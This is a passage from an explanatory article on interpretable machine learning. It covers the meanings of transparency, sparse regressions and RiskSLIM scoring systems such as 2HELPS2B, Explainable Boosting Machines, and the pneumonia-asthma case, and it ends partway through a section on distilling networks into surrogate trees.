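# Interpretable Machine Learning Methods: Simple Regressions and Distillation, Rule-Based Models, and Probing of Black Boxes

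## What makes a model interpretable

Interpretable machine learning methods are meant to show people why a predictive model gives the outputs it does. Some produce models simple enough to read. Others use a separate procedure to try to explain the behaviour of a finished model that is a black box, meaning that its workings are hidden or too complex to follow.

Lenders use predictive models to grant credit, and courts use them to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, so the people affected have an interest in the reasons for a prediction. Engineers do too, because flaws in a model do not always lower its test score. Molnar (2025), in the *Introduction* to his textbook on the field, lists models that scored well for bad reasons, including a whale detector that relied on artefacts in the audio files and a classifier of wolves and dogs that relied on snow in the background. *The Mythos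 of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) argues more generally that people ask for interpretability when the quantity that training optimises differs from what they care about. For example, an employer who screens job applicants wants productive staff but also a lawful and ethical process, and law and ethics are hard to express as a number to maximise.

### Learning from examples

Most of this work concerns supervised learning, in which an algorithm builds a model from examples with known answers. Each example has features (the input variables) and a label (the answer). For a lender, an example is a past borrower. The features might be whether she had paid late before and how much she owed, and the label is whether she later defaulted.

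During training, the algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to minimize a loss function, which measures how far predictions fall from labels. Squared loss penalizes large errors heavily. For a borrower who defaulted, a predicted default probability of 70 percent gives a loss of (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09, while a prediction of 10 percent gives a loss of 0.81.

A flexible enough model can match its training examples almost exactly, including their accidental patterns, and then fail on new cases. This is called overfitting. Because a low loss on the training examples is weak evidence that a model will work on new ones, researchers hold back some examples as test data and judge the model on those. They also use regularization, which adds a penalty for complexity to the loss. One common penalty grows with the absolute size of the weights and pushes the weights of barely relevant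 features to exactly zero. This helps prevent overfitting and leaves fewer features for a reader to examine.

### Four kinds of model

A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight, then adds up the results and a constant. In an example from Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*, an amusement park charges 2 euros to enter and half a euro per hour, so the constant is 2 and the weight on hours is 0.5. Logistic regression passes the same kind of sum through an S-shaped function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, which can serve as a probability.

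A decision tree is a branching series of questions about the features. Each answer leads to another question or to a leaf, which holds the prediction. The usual training algorithm is greedy. It picks the question that best splits the data, repeats the step on each part, and never revises an earlier choice.

A tree ensemble combines many trees. In a random forest, each tree trains on a different random sample of the data, and the forest averages their predictions or takes a vote. Boosting adds trees one at a time and fits each new tree to the errors that the earlier ones left.

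A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a simple nonlinear function (a popular one replaces negative numbers with zero) and passes the result to the next layer. A single prediction can involve millions of multiplications (Molnar, 2025, *Methods Overview*), too many for anyone to follow. During training, an algorithm uses derivatives to calculate how a tiny change in each weight would affect the loss, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

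People commonly consider linear models and single decision trees interpretable and neural networks uninterpretable, but they disagree about ensembles. Google describes decision forests as "highly interpretable". Molnar says that boosted ensembles do not count as interpretable, but that if each tree is limited to one split, the ensemble becomes something like a sum of one curve per feature, which a person can plot and read. Both sides understand how forests work but mean different things by "interpretable".

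### A loan model with two inputs

A small invented model helps to keep the different meanings, and the different methods, apart. It gives the risk that a loan applicant will default, in percent, from two yes-or-no features. L is 1 if the applicant has a record of late payments and 0 otherwise, and D is 1 if the applicant has high debt and 0 otherwise:

risk = 10 + 20L + 10D + 30LD

| Late payments (L) | High debt (D) | Risk of default |
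|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 0 | 30% |
| 0 | 1 | 20% |
| 1 | 1 | 70% |

Debt ratio and the number of late payments are realistic features for a credit model. Lipton reports that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, uses both in its credit models, which it trains with logistic regression, citing interpretability as a reason.

The last term, 30LD, is an interaction, which Molnar (2025) defines in *Feature Interaction* as the change in the prediction that remains after accounting for each feature's individual effect. Late payments raise an applicant's risk by 20 points if debt is low (from 10 to 30) and by 50 points if debt is high (from 20 to 70). High debt raises the risk by 10 points without late payments and by 40 points with them.

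No single number per feature fully describes the model. If we use a formula of the form c + aL + bD, the first three rows of the table require c = 10, a = 20 and b = 10, which gives 40 percent for the fourth row, 30 points too low. Raising a or b to correct the fourth row makes another row wrong. Anyone who wants one number for late payments has to choose 20, 50, or a compromise such as 35, and much of the disagreement between explanation methods comes from that choice.

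Models are hard to explain mostly because they have so many possible inputs. This model has two yes-or-no features, so there are only four possible applicants, and we could explain even an unreadable version of it by listing the four outputs. With thirty such features, the list would have more than a billion rows.

### Three senses of transparency

Lipton's paper is still the usual starting point for defining the field's terms. It divides ideas about interpretability into transparency, which concerns how a model works, and post hoc explanation, which extracts information from a model after training. Transparency has three senses.

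A model as a whole has *simulatability* if a person can take its inputs and parameters and carry out every calculation that leads to the prediction in reasonable time. The loan model passes this test easily. But passing depends much more on a model's size than its type. Lipton concluded that linear models, rule-based systems and trees are not intrinsically interpretable, because a large enough one can be less transparent than a compact neural network. He also observed that the size of a tree can grow much faster than the work of making one prediction with it. A full tree with twenty questions on every path has over a million leaves, but each applicant passes through only twenty steps, so a reader could check her own case without understanding the model.

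*Decomposability* means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning of its own. In the loan model, for example, the coefficient 20 is the extra risk from late payments for someone without high debt. Decomposability requires meaningful inputs, which can reduce accuracy. In The Gradient's *Interpretability in Machine Learning*, Owen Shen trained decision trees to recognise handwritten digits from five features that a person can understand, such as the width of the figure and its number of corners. A tree of depth three got 33 percent right on its own training data, and a tree of depth ten got about 50 percent. A tree of depth three on the raw pixels also reached 50 percent, but nobody could say why it split on those pixels and not others.

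Intuitive parts can also mislead. In Lipton's example of a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the other features include old age, infancy or weak immunity. A weight describes what a feature contributes given the rest of the model, not necessarily its effect in the world.

*Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure. Training a linear regression provably converges to a unique solution, but Lipton found no comparable guarantee for deep networks. Of Lipton's three senses of transparency, this one is furthest from what a loan applicant would want to know. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) uses the three senses to sort sixteen methods for a benchmark on 216 datasets. It places trees under simulatability, linear models under decomposability, and methods whose mathematical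 steps from input to output are open to inspection, such as predicting from the most similar stored examples, under algorithmic transparency. The term has therefore shifted from Lipton's meaning, since it now describes the finished model rather than the learning algorithm.

The term "interpretability" still has no agreed meaning, ten years after Lipton complained that it had none. Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, call the formal conditions for interpretability an open question and argue that any answer must be relative to a user. In their own proposal, the user has a fixed vocabulary and limited time. The model must apply the user's concepts as the user does, base its output only on those concepts, and combine them in ways the user can reason about. A rule with a thousand conditions fails the last requirement even if each condition is clear.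 *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026) attributes to Murphy (2023) the more pessimistic position that no universal mathematical definition exists or ever will.

Meanwhile, researchers use proxies for interpretability. Billa and colleagues used sparsity, meaning few non-zero weights or small trees, rather than scoring interpretability itself. Sparsity is a decent proxy for simulatability but a poor one for decomposability, since even a model with only three terms can have terms that are all meaningless to the reader.

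### Explaining a model after training

In post hoc explanation, a separate method produces an account of a trained model. The account might be a sentence, a heat map over an image, a list of similar past cases or a set of numbers. Developers can keep the most accurate model available, but the explanation and the prediction come from different processes. Lipton compared this with people, whose accounts of their own decisions may have little to do with how they reached them, and warned that a method optimised to satisfy its audience can produce plausible but wrong explanations. *GFGE* (2026), which proposes a common framework for explanation methods, defines post hoc interpretability as a capacity to derive information about a model, and adds that this capacity guarantees neither fidelity nor benefit to the user. Experiments with people are needed to find out whether users benefit.

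Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers a single prediction, while a global one describes the whole model, often as an average over a dataset. For the loan applicant with both problems, a local explanation might show that a clean payment record would lower the risk from 70 percent to 20. For an applicant with low debt, the same change lowers it from 30 percent to 10. A global summary averages the two effects, so it depends on the mix of applicants. If one applicant in ten has high debt, the average effect of late payments is 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 50 = 23 points, although the effect for each individual applicant is either 20 or 50 points.

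One common post hoc method is to fit a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the outputs of a complex one. A surrogate's fidelity is how closely its outputs match those of the model it copies, while a model's accuracy is how closely its outputs match real outcomes. A surrogate can be more accurate than the original model and still be a bad copy of it. For example, the formula 10 + 20L + 10D agrees with the loan model on three kinds of applicant but gives 40 percent instead of 70 for the fourth, applicants with both problems. If 40 percent of those applicants actually default, the surrogate is the more accurate model, but an applicant with both problems who relied on it to learn how the lender treats her would be off by 30 points. Many explanations, such as heat maps, make no predictions of their own, so fidelity in this sense does not apply to them. The broader term is faithfulness, which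 is how well an explanation reflects what the model responds to.

### Three families and the access they need

*Interpretable Machine Learning* (Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl, 2020) sorts methods by whether they examine a model's components, its sensitivity to changes in the input, or a surrogate. Grouping the methods slightly differently, into three families, makes it easier to compare what each one requires.

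The first family consists of small regressions and simple copies distilled from complex models. An analyst can fit a small regression using labelled training data alone. To distil a copy, she needs inputs and the ability to run them through the complex model, whose outputs she uses in place of labels.

The second family consists of models made of logical rules, such as decision trees. Analysts usually train these models directly on labelled data, but they can also fit them to another model's outputs and use them as surrogates.

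The third family of methods probes a finished model by varying its inputs and observing its outputs. (In language model research, "probing" often means training a small classifier on a network's internal activations to find out what information they contain.) Molnar describes the steps common to methods that work on any model: sample some data, alter it, get the model's predictions for the altered data, and aggregate the results. This requires only the ability to query the model and some realistic data to start from.

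Gradient methods are the exception within the third family because they need access to the inside of the network. They calculate the derivative of the output with respect to each input, using the same calculus that training applies to the weights. An older edition of Molnar's book states, in *Taxonomy of Interpretability Methods*, that model-agnostic tools by definition have no access to weights or structure. By that standard, gradient methods are not strictly black-box methods, even though people often use them on models too complex to read. Someone without access to the network can approximate a derivative by changing one input slightly at a time, but this requires an extra query per feature, or 784 extra queries for one of Shen's small digit images. Derivatives are useless for a tree ensemble because its output changes in jumps, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere.

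*Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) treats access to a model as independent of whether anyone can understand its mechanism. Access includes whether outsiders can query the model and whether its parameters and code are public. If a lender kept the four-term loan formula secret, it would be a black box to applicants, even though any of them could understand it in a minute if they saw it.

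### From least squares to "explainable AI"

The oldest of these methods long predate computers. Legendre and Gauss used linear regression at the beginning of the nineteenth century, and the statistical tradition that grew from it restricts the form of a model in advance so that a person can interpret each coefficient. Research on decision rules and trees has been active since the middle of the twentieth century. Machine learning researchers, by contrast, mostly let models grow as complex as predictive performance justified, as Molnar and colleagues recount, and interpretability remained a side interest. One milestone was the random forest, which Leo Breiman published in 2001 with a built-in measure of feature importance.

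Interest in explaining models rose steeply around 2015, a few years after a deep neural network won the ImageNet image-recognition contest. Molnar and colleagues date the rise by counting web searches and papers that use the terms "interpretable machine learning" and "explainable AI". These counts partly reflect a change of vocabulary, since earlier researchers often did the same work under other names. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin and colleagues (2021) complained that people wrongly included the older field under the new label, and that review papers failed to distinguish explaining a black box from designing an interpretable model. The distinction matters to Rudin because she argues that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of black boxes.

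Much of the growth since 2015 has been in post hoc methods that work on any model. Work on regression and rule learning continued, and many of the newer methods are built around a small regression or a short list of rules.

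## Small regressions, scoring systems and additive models

One way to get a readable model is to restrict its form before training. A linear regression can only add up weighted features, so anyone who knows the weights, or coefficients, knows the whole model. Suppose that a lender's past borrowers defaulted at exactly the rates in the loan model, and that the four kinds of borrower were equally common. Least squares, which picks the coefficients with the smallest average squared error, gives

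risk = 2.5 + 35L + 25D

The coefficient 35 means that, for two borrowers with the same debt status, the formula gives the one with late payments a risk 35 points higher than the one without. This is the average of the two true differences, 20 and 50. Because the formula has no interaction term, it misses each of the four true rates by 7.5 points.

Logistic regression turns such a sum, the score s, into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Its coefficients describe changes in the odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. Adding 1 to the score multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7. For a borrower with low debt, late payments raise the risk from 10 percent (odds of 1 to 9) to 30 percent (3 to 7). This multiplies the odds by 3.9, a coefficient of 1.35.

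In a logistic regression, the same coefficient adds many percentage points to a risk near 50 percent and few to a risk near 0 or 100. A logistic regression that matches the first three rows of the loan table therefore gives 49 percent for the fourth. The linear formula that matched the same rows gave 40 percent. The true rate is 70 percent, so the logistic regression still misses part of the interaction.

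### The lasso and a limit on features

With hundreds of features, even a linear regression is too long to read. The lasso shortens it by minimizing

(1/n) Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² + λ Σ |βⱼ|

The first term is the average squared difference between outcomes y and predictions ŷ over n examples. The second is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients β, excluding the constant. The analyst chooses λ, which sets how much weight this sum gets.

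A coefficient ends at exactly zero when even a small first step away from zero would add more to the penalty than it takes off the squared error. Each later step of the same size adds the same amount to the penalty but reduces the error by less, so going further would not help. A penalty on squared coefficients, known as ridge, does not have this effect because it barely rises near zero, so a small first step nearly always reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty.

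In the loan example, each coefficient shrinks by 2λ until it reaches zero. With λ = 5, the coefficients are 25 for late payments and 15 for debt. With λ = 12.5, the coefficient for debt is zero, but the one for late payments has also fallen from 35 to 10, and the formula is 27.5 + 10L. It predicts a 37.5 percent risk of default for borrowers with late payments, although half of them default.

A direct limit on the number of features does not shrink the coefficients that remain. The best formula with one feature is 15 + 35L, which is right on average both for borrowers with late payments and for those without. But the best formula under a direct limit is much harder to compute, because each feature is either in or out, and there are 1.7 million ways to choose five features from 48. The lasso's objective is convex, meaning bowl-shaped, so an algorithm can go downhill to the best solution. Many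 analysts use the lasso only to select features and then refit the coefficients without the penalty.

### Scoring systems with whole-number points

Doctors and courts often use even simpler models, with small whole-number points that a person can add up without a calculator. The sociologist Ernest Burgess published one for predicting parole violations in 1928. A panel of experts chose the points for CHADS₂, a score for stroke risk. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or more, and two for an earlier stroke.

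Berk Ustun and Cynthia Rudin developed methods that learn the points from data. Their supersparse linear integer model (SLIM) minimizes the number of misclassified examples plus a penalty for each feature used, and allows only whole-number coefficients. *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) reports that it took under ten minutes to fit on 1,922 examples. SLIM gives a yes-or-no answer, which is too little for a doctor who wants to know how high a risk is. Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, therefore introduced RiskSLIM, which minimizes

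(1/n) Σ log(1 + e^(−yᵢsᵢ)) + C₀ × (number of features used)

Here y is +1 if the event happened and −1 if it did not, and s is the total score including a constant. The first term is the logistic loss used in logistic regression. It penalises confident mistakes heavily and favours probabilities that match observed rates. C₀ is the penalty for each feature, so a feature stays in the model only if it lowers the average loss by more than C₀. The points must be whole numbers in a small range, such as −5 to 5, and users can add other requirements, for instance that an earlier seizure must never lower the predicted risk.

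Checking every combination of points would take far too long. RiskSLIM's algorithm splits the possible combinations into regions and calculates a lower bound on the loss in each. The bounds come from planes tangent to the loss function, which is convex and so never falls below them. The algorithm discards any region whose bound is worse than the best score found so far. When no region is left, this proves that no better score exists under the same restrictions. If time runs out first, the bounds still show how far from optimal the score could be. With 20 minutes per dataset, Ustun and Rudin proved optimality on two of six datasets. On the hardest, a spam dataset, a gap of 28 percent remained between the score's objective and the lower bound.

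The traditional shortcut is to fit a logistic regression and round its coefficients to integers. Coefficients between -0.5 and 0.5 round to zero, so useful features disappear. On one telemarketing dataset every feature disappeared, and the model gave everyone the same risk. To avoid this, people often multiply all the coefficients by a constant before rounding. That barely affects how people are ranked, but it makes the probabilities too extreme. For example, a score of 1 means a risk of 73 percent, and tripling it to 3 raises the predicted risk to 95 percent.

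Ustun and Rudin compared the approaches using at most five features. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted and observed risk. AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On census data, where the task was to predict who earned over $50,000, the results were:

| Method | Calibration error | AUC |
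|---|---|---|
| Rounding | 10.5% | 0.787 |
| Rescaling, then rounding | 19.5% | 0.813 |
| One point per feature, plus or minus | 25.4% | 0.814 |
| RiskSLIM | 2.6% | 0.854 |

Most of this gain is available without exact optimization. Ustun and Rudin also tried rounding 1,100 regressions, adjusting the points of each to reduce the loss, and keeping the best. On the census data, this matched RiskSLIM's AUC with a calibration error of 3.1 percent, and on data about rearrest it was better calibrated than RiskSLIM. RiskSLIM's advantage was clearer when a score had to meet many practical requirements. For a seizure score limited to four features, with further rules about which could appear together, RiskSLIM reached an AUC of 0.80, while the best rounding method reached about 0.75. An ordinary logistic regression with 26 features reached 0.845, so using the short form meaningfully reduced the AUC.

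### A seizure score in hospitals

An earlier seizure score from the same collaboration with Massachusetts General Hospital, called 2HELPS2B, is now in clinical use. Seizures in very ill patients often have no visible signs, so hospitals look for them with an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity. Continuous monitoring is expensive, and the score helps to decide who needs it. RiskSLIM chose its six items from 87 candidate variables in 5,427 recordings. A patient gets two points for brief bursts of rhythmic discharges, and one point for each of the following:

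- an earlier seizure
- isolated epileptic discharges
- any of three specified periodic or rhythmic patterns
- fast, sharp or rhythmic activity on top of those patterns
- a pattern that repeats more than twice a second

A patient with an earlier seizure and isolated discharges has two points. The published risks correspond to a constant of −3, so s = 2 − 3 = −1 and the risk is 1/(1 + e) = 27 percent.

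*Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score* (Struck, Tabaeizadeh Fesharaki and colleagues, 2020) tested the score on 2,111 new patients at six centres. The AUC was 0.804, compared with 0.819 on the original data, and the calibration error was 4.0 percent, compared with 2.7 percent.

| Points | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk | under 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% |
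| Actual risk, original data | 3% | 12% | 34% | 52% | 71% | 84% |
| Actual risk, new patients | 4% | 15% | 34% | 55% | 75% | 93% |

For new patients with at least one point, the score consistently slightly underestimated seizure risk, but it still separated higher-risk from lower-risk patients well enough to guide monitoring. Patients with no points after the first hour of recording had about a 3 percent chance of a seizure in the next three days, and Struck and colleagues considered one hour enough for them.

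Doctors have followed this advice only in part. Valaparla, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization of continuous EEG monitoring in the inpatient setting*, added the score to EEG reports at three hospital campuses in Texas. Average monitoring time for patients with two points or fewer fell by 22.5 percent, but those with no points still spent 16 hours on the monitor instead of the advised one. They report that none of these low-risk patients had a seizure, but this is weak evidence of safety because the study excluded patients who had seizures during monitoring. More usefully, all 18 patients excluded for that reason had scored above two in the first hour.

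The score may also work where continuous monitoring is unavailable. Hsiao, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units*, applied it to 670 short recordings, most lasting 20 to 30 minutes, at a hospital in Taiwan. Seizures followed 12 percent of the recordings that scored one point and all five that scored four or more.

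### One curve per feature

Scoring systems and linear regressions both assume that a feature's effect is a straight line or a single step. Real effects often bend. A debt ratio might make no difference to default up to 40 percent of income and then matter a great deal. A generalized additive model, which the statisticians Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani introduced in the 1980s, replaces each coefficient with a curve:

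score = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

The score can be the prediction itself or, as in logistic regression, the logarithm of the odds. Either way, a reader can plot each curve to see what its feature contributes at every value. Modern versions add a few pairwise terms f(xᵢ, xⱼ), which a reader can view as heat maps. With one such term, an additive model can reproduce the loan model exactly.

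The best-known modern version is the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), part of Microsoft Research's open-source package InterpretML. An EBM builds its curves by boosting small trees that can each use only one feature, and the algorithm takes the features in turn (Liyanage and Thayasivam, 2025, *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability*).

On the loan data, with squared loss, training begins by predicting the average default rate, 32.5 percent, for everyone. The first tree may use only L. Borrowers with late payments default 17.5 points more often than the average and the others 17.5 points less, so the tree outputs +17.5 and −17.5. The algorithm adds only a fraction of this, say a tenth, which moves the curve for L to +1.75 and −1.75. The next tree may use only D and output +12.5 and −12.5, which moves the curve for D to +1.25 and −1.25.

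In the second round, the tree for L is fitted to the 15.75 points still unexplained and adds a tenth of that. After many rounds the two curves settle at ±17.5 and ±12.5, which is the least-squares formula in another form. Real EBMs usually take much smaller steps. Cycling through the features in small steps keeps the model from attributing a shared pattern entirely to whichever feature comes first.

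Next, the algorithm looks for pairs of features that explain the remaining error. Here the first stage's predictions are 7.5 points too low for borrowers with neither problem or both, and 7.5 points too high for those with only one. A pairwise term for L and D corrects this. The prediction for a borrower with both problems is then 32.5 + 17.5 + 12.5 + 7.5 = 70 percent, and these four numbers fully explain it.

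An EBM repeats the procedure on different subsamples of the data and averages the resulting curves, which makes them more stable. It then replaces the thousands of trees with one lookup table per feature or pair, so it predicts by looking up a few numbers and adding them. Analysts can also use such a model as a surrogate for a black box.

### The asthma patients

A well-known argument for readable models comes from predicting pneumonia deaths. In the 1990s, researchers trained several kinds of model on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, but a rule-learning method trained on the same records produced a rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

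Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. In the records, however, pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than other pneumonia patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. The rule was correct for patients who would get the usual care, but using it to send someone home could have been fatal, because that patient would have lost the treatment that kept the death rate low. The researchers chose logistic regression over the neural network because, although they could have dealt with the asthma pattern, they had no way to know what similar patterns the network had learned.

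Caruana and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, returned to the problem using an additive model with pairwise terms, the direct forerunner of the EBM. Asthma had its own term, which visibly lowered the predicted risk. An analyst could delete the term, or have doctors redraw it, without changing the rest of the model. The plots revealed other suspicious effects. For example, a history of chest pain also appeared to be protective, probably because such patients get attention quickly.

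Test accuracy would not have revealed the problem, because the asthma patients in the test data had also received intensive care. Correcting the model would probably make its test score slightly worse. The additive form made it possible to inspect the term, but someone with medical knowledge still had to look at it and recognise that it was dangerous.

### Accuracy against boosted trees

*FlagGAM* (Zhao and Welsch, 2026) gives an estimate of how much accuracy an additive model loses. It compared several methods on six classification datasets, with 1,000 random training/test splits for each. One of the methods, XGBoost, is a popular boosted tree ensemble that can use any combination of features. The numbers are AUCs.

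| Dataset | Logistic regression | EBM | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.836 | 0.855 | 0.866 |
| Breast cancer | 0.985 | 0.991 | 0.992 |
| Heart disease | 0.865 | 0.895 | 0.908 |
| German credit | 0.758 | 0.792 | 0.815 |
| Census income | 0.903 | 0.921 | 0.928 |
| Bank marketing | 0.784 | 0.807 | 0.821 |

The EBM closed between 60 and 86 percent of the gap between logistic regression and XGBoost, even though Zhao and Welsch had switched off its pairwise terms. It does better in the figures that Liyanage and Thayasivam reproduce from InterpretML's own documentation, matching XGBoost on census income and beating it on heart disease by 0.898 to 0.851. But XGBoost scored 0.908 on heart disease in Zhao and Welsch's tests, so small differences between methods on this small dataset mean little.

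Larger comparisons show a clearer loss of accuracy. *TabArena* (2025), a continually updated benchmark for tabular data, rates methods with Elo scores, as in chess. With tuning and with several versions of each model combined, the EBM scored 1292, XGBoost 1446 and LightGBM, another boosted tree method, 1532. The 240-point gap means that the EBM should beat LightGBM on about one dataset in five. With default settings the two scored about the same (1202 and 1206), so much of LightGBM's lead came from tuning and combining models. A combination of several EBMs is still an additive model, because their curves can be averaged.

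Boosted trees are no longer the strongest alternative to readable models. In the November 2026 standings in *TabAbax* (2026), which cover 51 datasets, tuned and ensembled LightGBM scores 1,410. Kumo-Tabular, a large pretrained model for general tabular data, scores 1,957 with default settings. People who choose a readable model may therefore be giving up more accuracy than they would have in 2025.

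Among readable models, EBMs are a strong default for predicting quantities. In the comparison by Billa and colleagues, which included no boosted tree ensembles, EBMs and symbolic regression (a search for a short formula that fits the data) did best on the 137 regression datasets, and linear models were near the bottom. On the 79 classification datasets, the EBM was only slightly ahead and most methods' results overlapped. For a yes-or-no outcome, logistic regression or a scoring system is therefore a sensible first choice, before testing whether an EBM's curves improve the predictions.

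### Confidence intervals for the curves

A bump in a curve may reflect a real effect or a few unusual cases. Linear regression has standard formulas for the uncertainty of a coefficient, but ordinary EBMs estimate the uncertainty of a curve by retraining on many resampled datasets, which is slow and has little theory behind it.

Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*, changed how these models are trained to make a formula possible. Their algorithm keeps a running average of all the trees, each multiplied by a learning rate λ, instead of adding each new tree to the earlier ones. New trees fit the part of the true signal g that the current average f does not explain, so the average settles where f = λ(g − f). Solving for f gives λg/(1 + λ), which is too small by a known factor, so the algorithm scales it back up at the end.

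In the limit, each point on a curve is a weighted sum of the training outcomes. If the weights are r₁, …, rₙ and the noise in the outcomes has standard deviation σ, an approximate 95 percent interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96σ√(r₁² + … + rₙ²). EBMs group each feature's values into at most a few hundred bins. Fang and colleagues do the calculation on these bins, so the time needed to compute the intervals does not grow with the number of examples.

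The proofs assume that the true relationship is a sum of one smooth curve per feature. The interaction in the loan model violates this assumption. The intervals also cover only the uncertainty from limited data. With enough pneumonia patients, the interval around the asthma effect would be narrow and entirely on the wrong side of zero.

### Correlated features and causal claims

Coefficients and curves are hardest to trust when features are strongly correlated. Suppose the lender gets records of late payments from two credit bureaus, L₁ and L₂, which almost always agree. The formulas 35L₁, 35L₂ and 60L₁ − 25L₂ give the same answer whenever the bureaus agree, so the few borrowers on whom they disagree determine which formula fits best. A new sample could easily favor a different formula. In a linear regression with two features whose correlation is 0.95, the variance of each coefficient is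 about ten times what it would be with uncorrelated features. A reader who sees the −25 in the third formula might conclude that late payments at the second bureau make a borrower safer.

Penalties reduce this instability, but the result can still mislead. The lasso rules out 60L₁ − 25L₂, whose coefficients have a total absolute size of 85 instead of 35, but it tends to keep one bureau's variable and drop the other's, and which one it keeps may depend on chance variation in the sample. Ridge and EBMs tend to divide the effect between the two, so each bureau's variable looks about half as important as late payments really are. All of these models could predict equally well.

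Even a stable coefficient may not be a causal effect. The 35 points for late payments do not mean that erasing the record would make a borrower 35 points safer, because whatever caused the late payments, such as an unsteady income, would remain. To estimate a causal effect, an analyst needs either an experiment or assumptions about what else influences the outcome, and the analyst cannot check those assumptions with the regression.

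The two problems can combine when people try to repair a model. If an analyst removed asthma from the pneumonia data and retrained, features correlated with asthma, such as other lung conditions, could take over part of its misleading effect and make it harder to spot. It is safer to keep asthma in during training and edit its term afterwards. But setting the term to zero only stops the model from treating asthma as protective. Analysts cannot estimate from the records how dangerous pneumonia would be for asthma patients without intensive care if nearly all of them received it.

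## Distilling a complex model into a simple one

Small regressions and additive models can also serve as surrogates, which are fitted to imitate a complex model. This fitting is called distillation, with the complex model as the teacher and the surrogate as the student. A global surrogate describes the teacher's behaviour over its whole range of inputs.

The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect or generate inputs. These can be the teacher's own training data or, as lecture slides from the Politecnico di Torino (2024) note, new data with a similar distribution.
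2. Run each input through the teacher and record the output as its label.
3. Choose a kind of model that people can read, and fit it to those labels.
4. Measure the student's fidelity on fresh inputs, which played no part in the fitting.

None of these steps needs real outcomes. This makes labels cheap, since a lender may wait years to find out whether a borrower defaults but can get a predicted risk at once. It also limits what an analyst can conclude. *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning* (2024) compares surrogates to the toy models of the natural and social sciences, except that a surrogate represents another model and not something in the world. If a teacher wrongly lowers the risk for asthma patients, a good copy will do the same. (Engineers also use the word "surrogate" for a fast stand-in for a slow simulation. As Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable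 and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, point out, such a stand-in is often a black box itself.)

If the outputs are classes, fidelity is usually the share of inputs on which teacher and student agree. For numerical outputs, a common measure is R-squared:

R² = 1 − Σ (gᵢ − fᵢ)² / Σ (fᵢ − f̄)²

Here fᵢ is the teacher's output for input i, gᵢ is the student's, and f̄ is the teacher's average output. A student that matches the teacher on every input scores 1, and one that always outputs f̄ scores 0.

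### A good fit and a wrong explanation

Suppose the loan model were a black box, and an analyst queried it for all four kinds of applicant and weighted them equally. The best additive copy is again 2.5 + 35L + 25D. It is 7.5 points off in every case, so its squared errors add up to 225. The squared distances of the four outputs from their mean add up to 2,075, so R² = 1 − 225/2,075 = 0.89.

There is no agreed threshold for accepting a surrogate. A score of 0.89 sounds high, but this copy would misinform every applicant who relied on it. For someone with neither problem, it gives a risk of 2.5 percent, while the model gives 10 percent. For an applicant with only high debt, the model gives 20 percent and the copy gives 27.5. If the lender refuses anyone above 25 percent, she gets the loan, but the copy implies a refusal. For an applicant with both problems, a clean payment record would lower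 the risk by 50 percentage points in the model but only 35 in the copy.

The errors can also concentrate in one small group. Suppose one applicant in ten has late payments, one in ten has high debt, and the two are independent. The best additive copy is then 9.7 + 23L + 13D.

| Late payments (L) | High debt (D) | Loan model | Copy, all four kinds equally common | Copy, both problems rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
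| 0 | 0 | 10% | 2.5% | 9.7% |
| 1 | 0 | 30% | 37.5% | 32.7% |
| 0 | 1 | 20% | 27.5% | 22.7% |
| 1 | 1 | 70% | 62.5% | 45.7% |

The second copy has an R-squared of 0.90 and an average error of less than one point. But it is 24 points too low for the 1% of applicants who have both problems, and they are the most likely to be refused and to ask why.

An analyst can catch this by comparing teacher and student group by group, or by querying the teacher about the one case in question. Even exact agreement on that case is not enough, because an explanation usually also implies what would happen if a feature were different. For an applicant with both problems, the formula 20 + 50LD gives a risk of 70 percent, exactly like the loan model. But if she paid off her debt, the formula would give 20 percent and the loan model 30. One response is to fit a separate surrogate around each case, as the method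 LIME does.

### Trees extracted from networks

In 1996, Craven and Shavlik used TREPAN, an early general method for distilling a network into a readable model, to turn neural networks into decision trees (*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*).

Ordinary tree algorithms run short of data as the tree grows, because each question divides the remaining examples. TREPAN avoids this by generating artificial inputs that satisfy all the answers on the path so far and labeling them with the network. Even deep in the tree, it therefore has at least 1,000 examples, real and artificial combined, for choosing a question. It draws each feature's value separately, in proportion to how often that value occurs in the training data. This can produce impossible combinations, such as a 20-year-old with thirty years of credit history, so the tree may partly describe the network's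 behavior on such inputs.

TREPAN also decides where to grow the tree next. For each leaf it calculates

(share of inputs that reach the leaf) × (1 − fidelity at the leaf)

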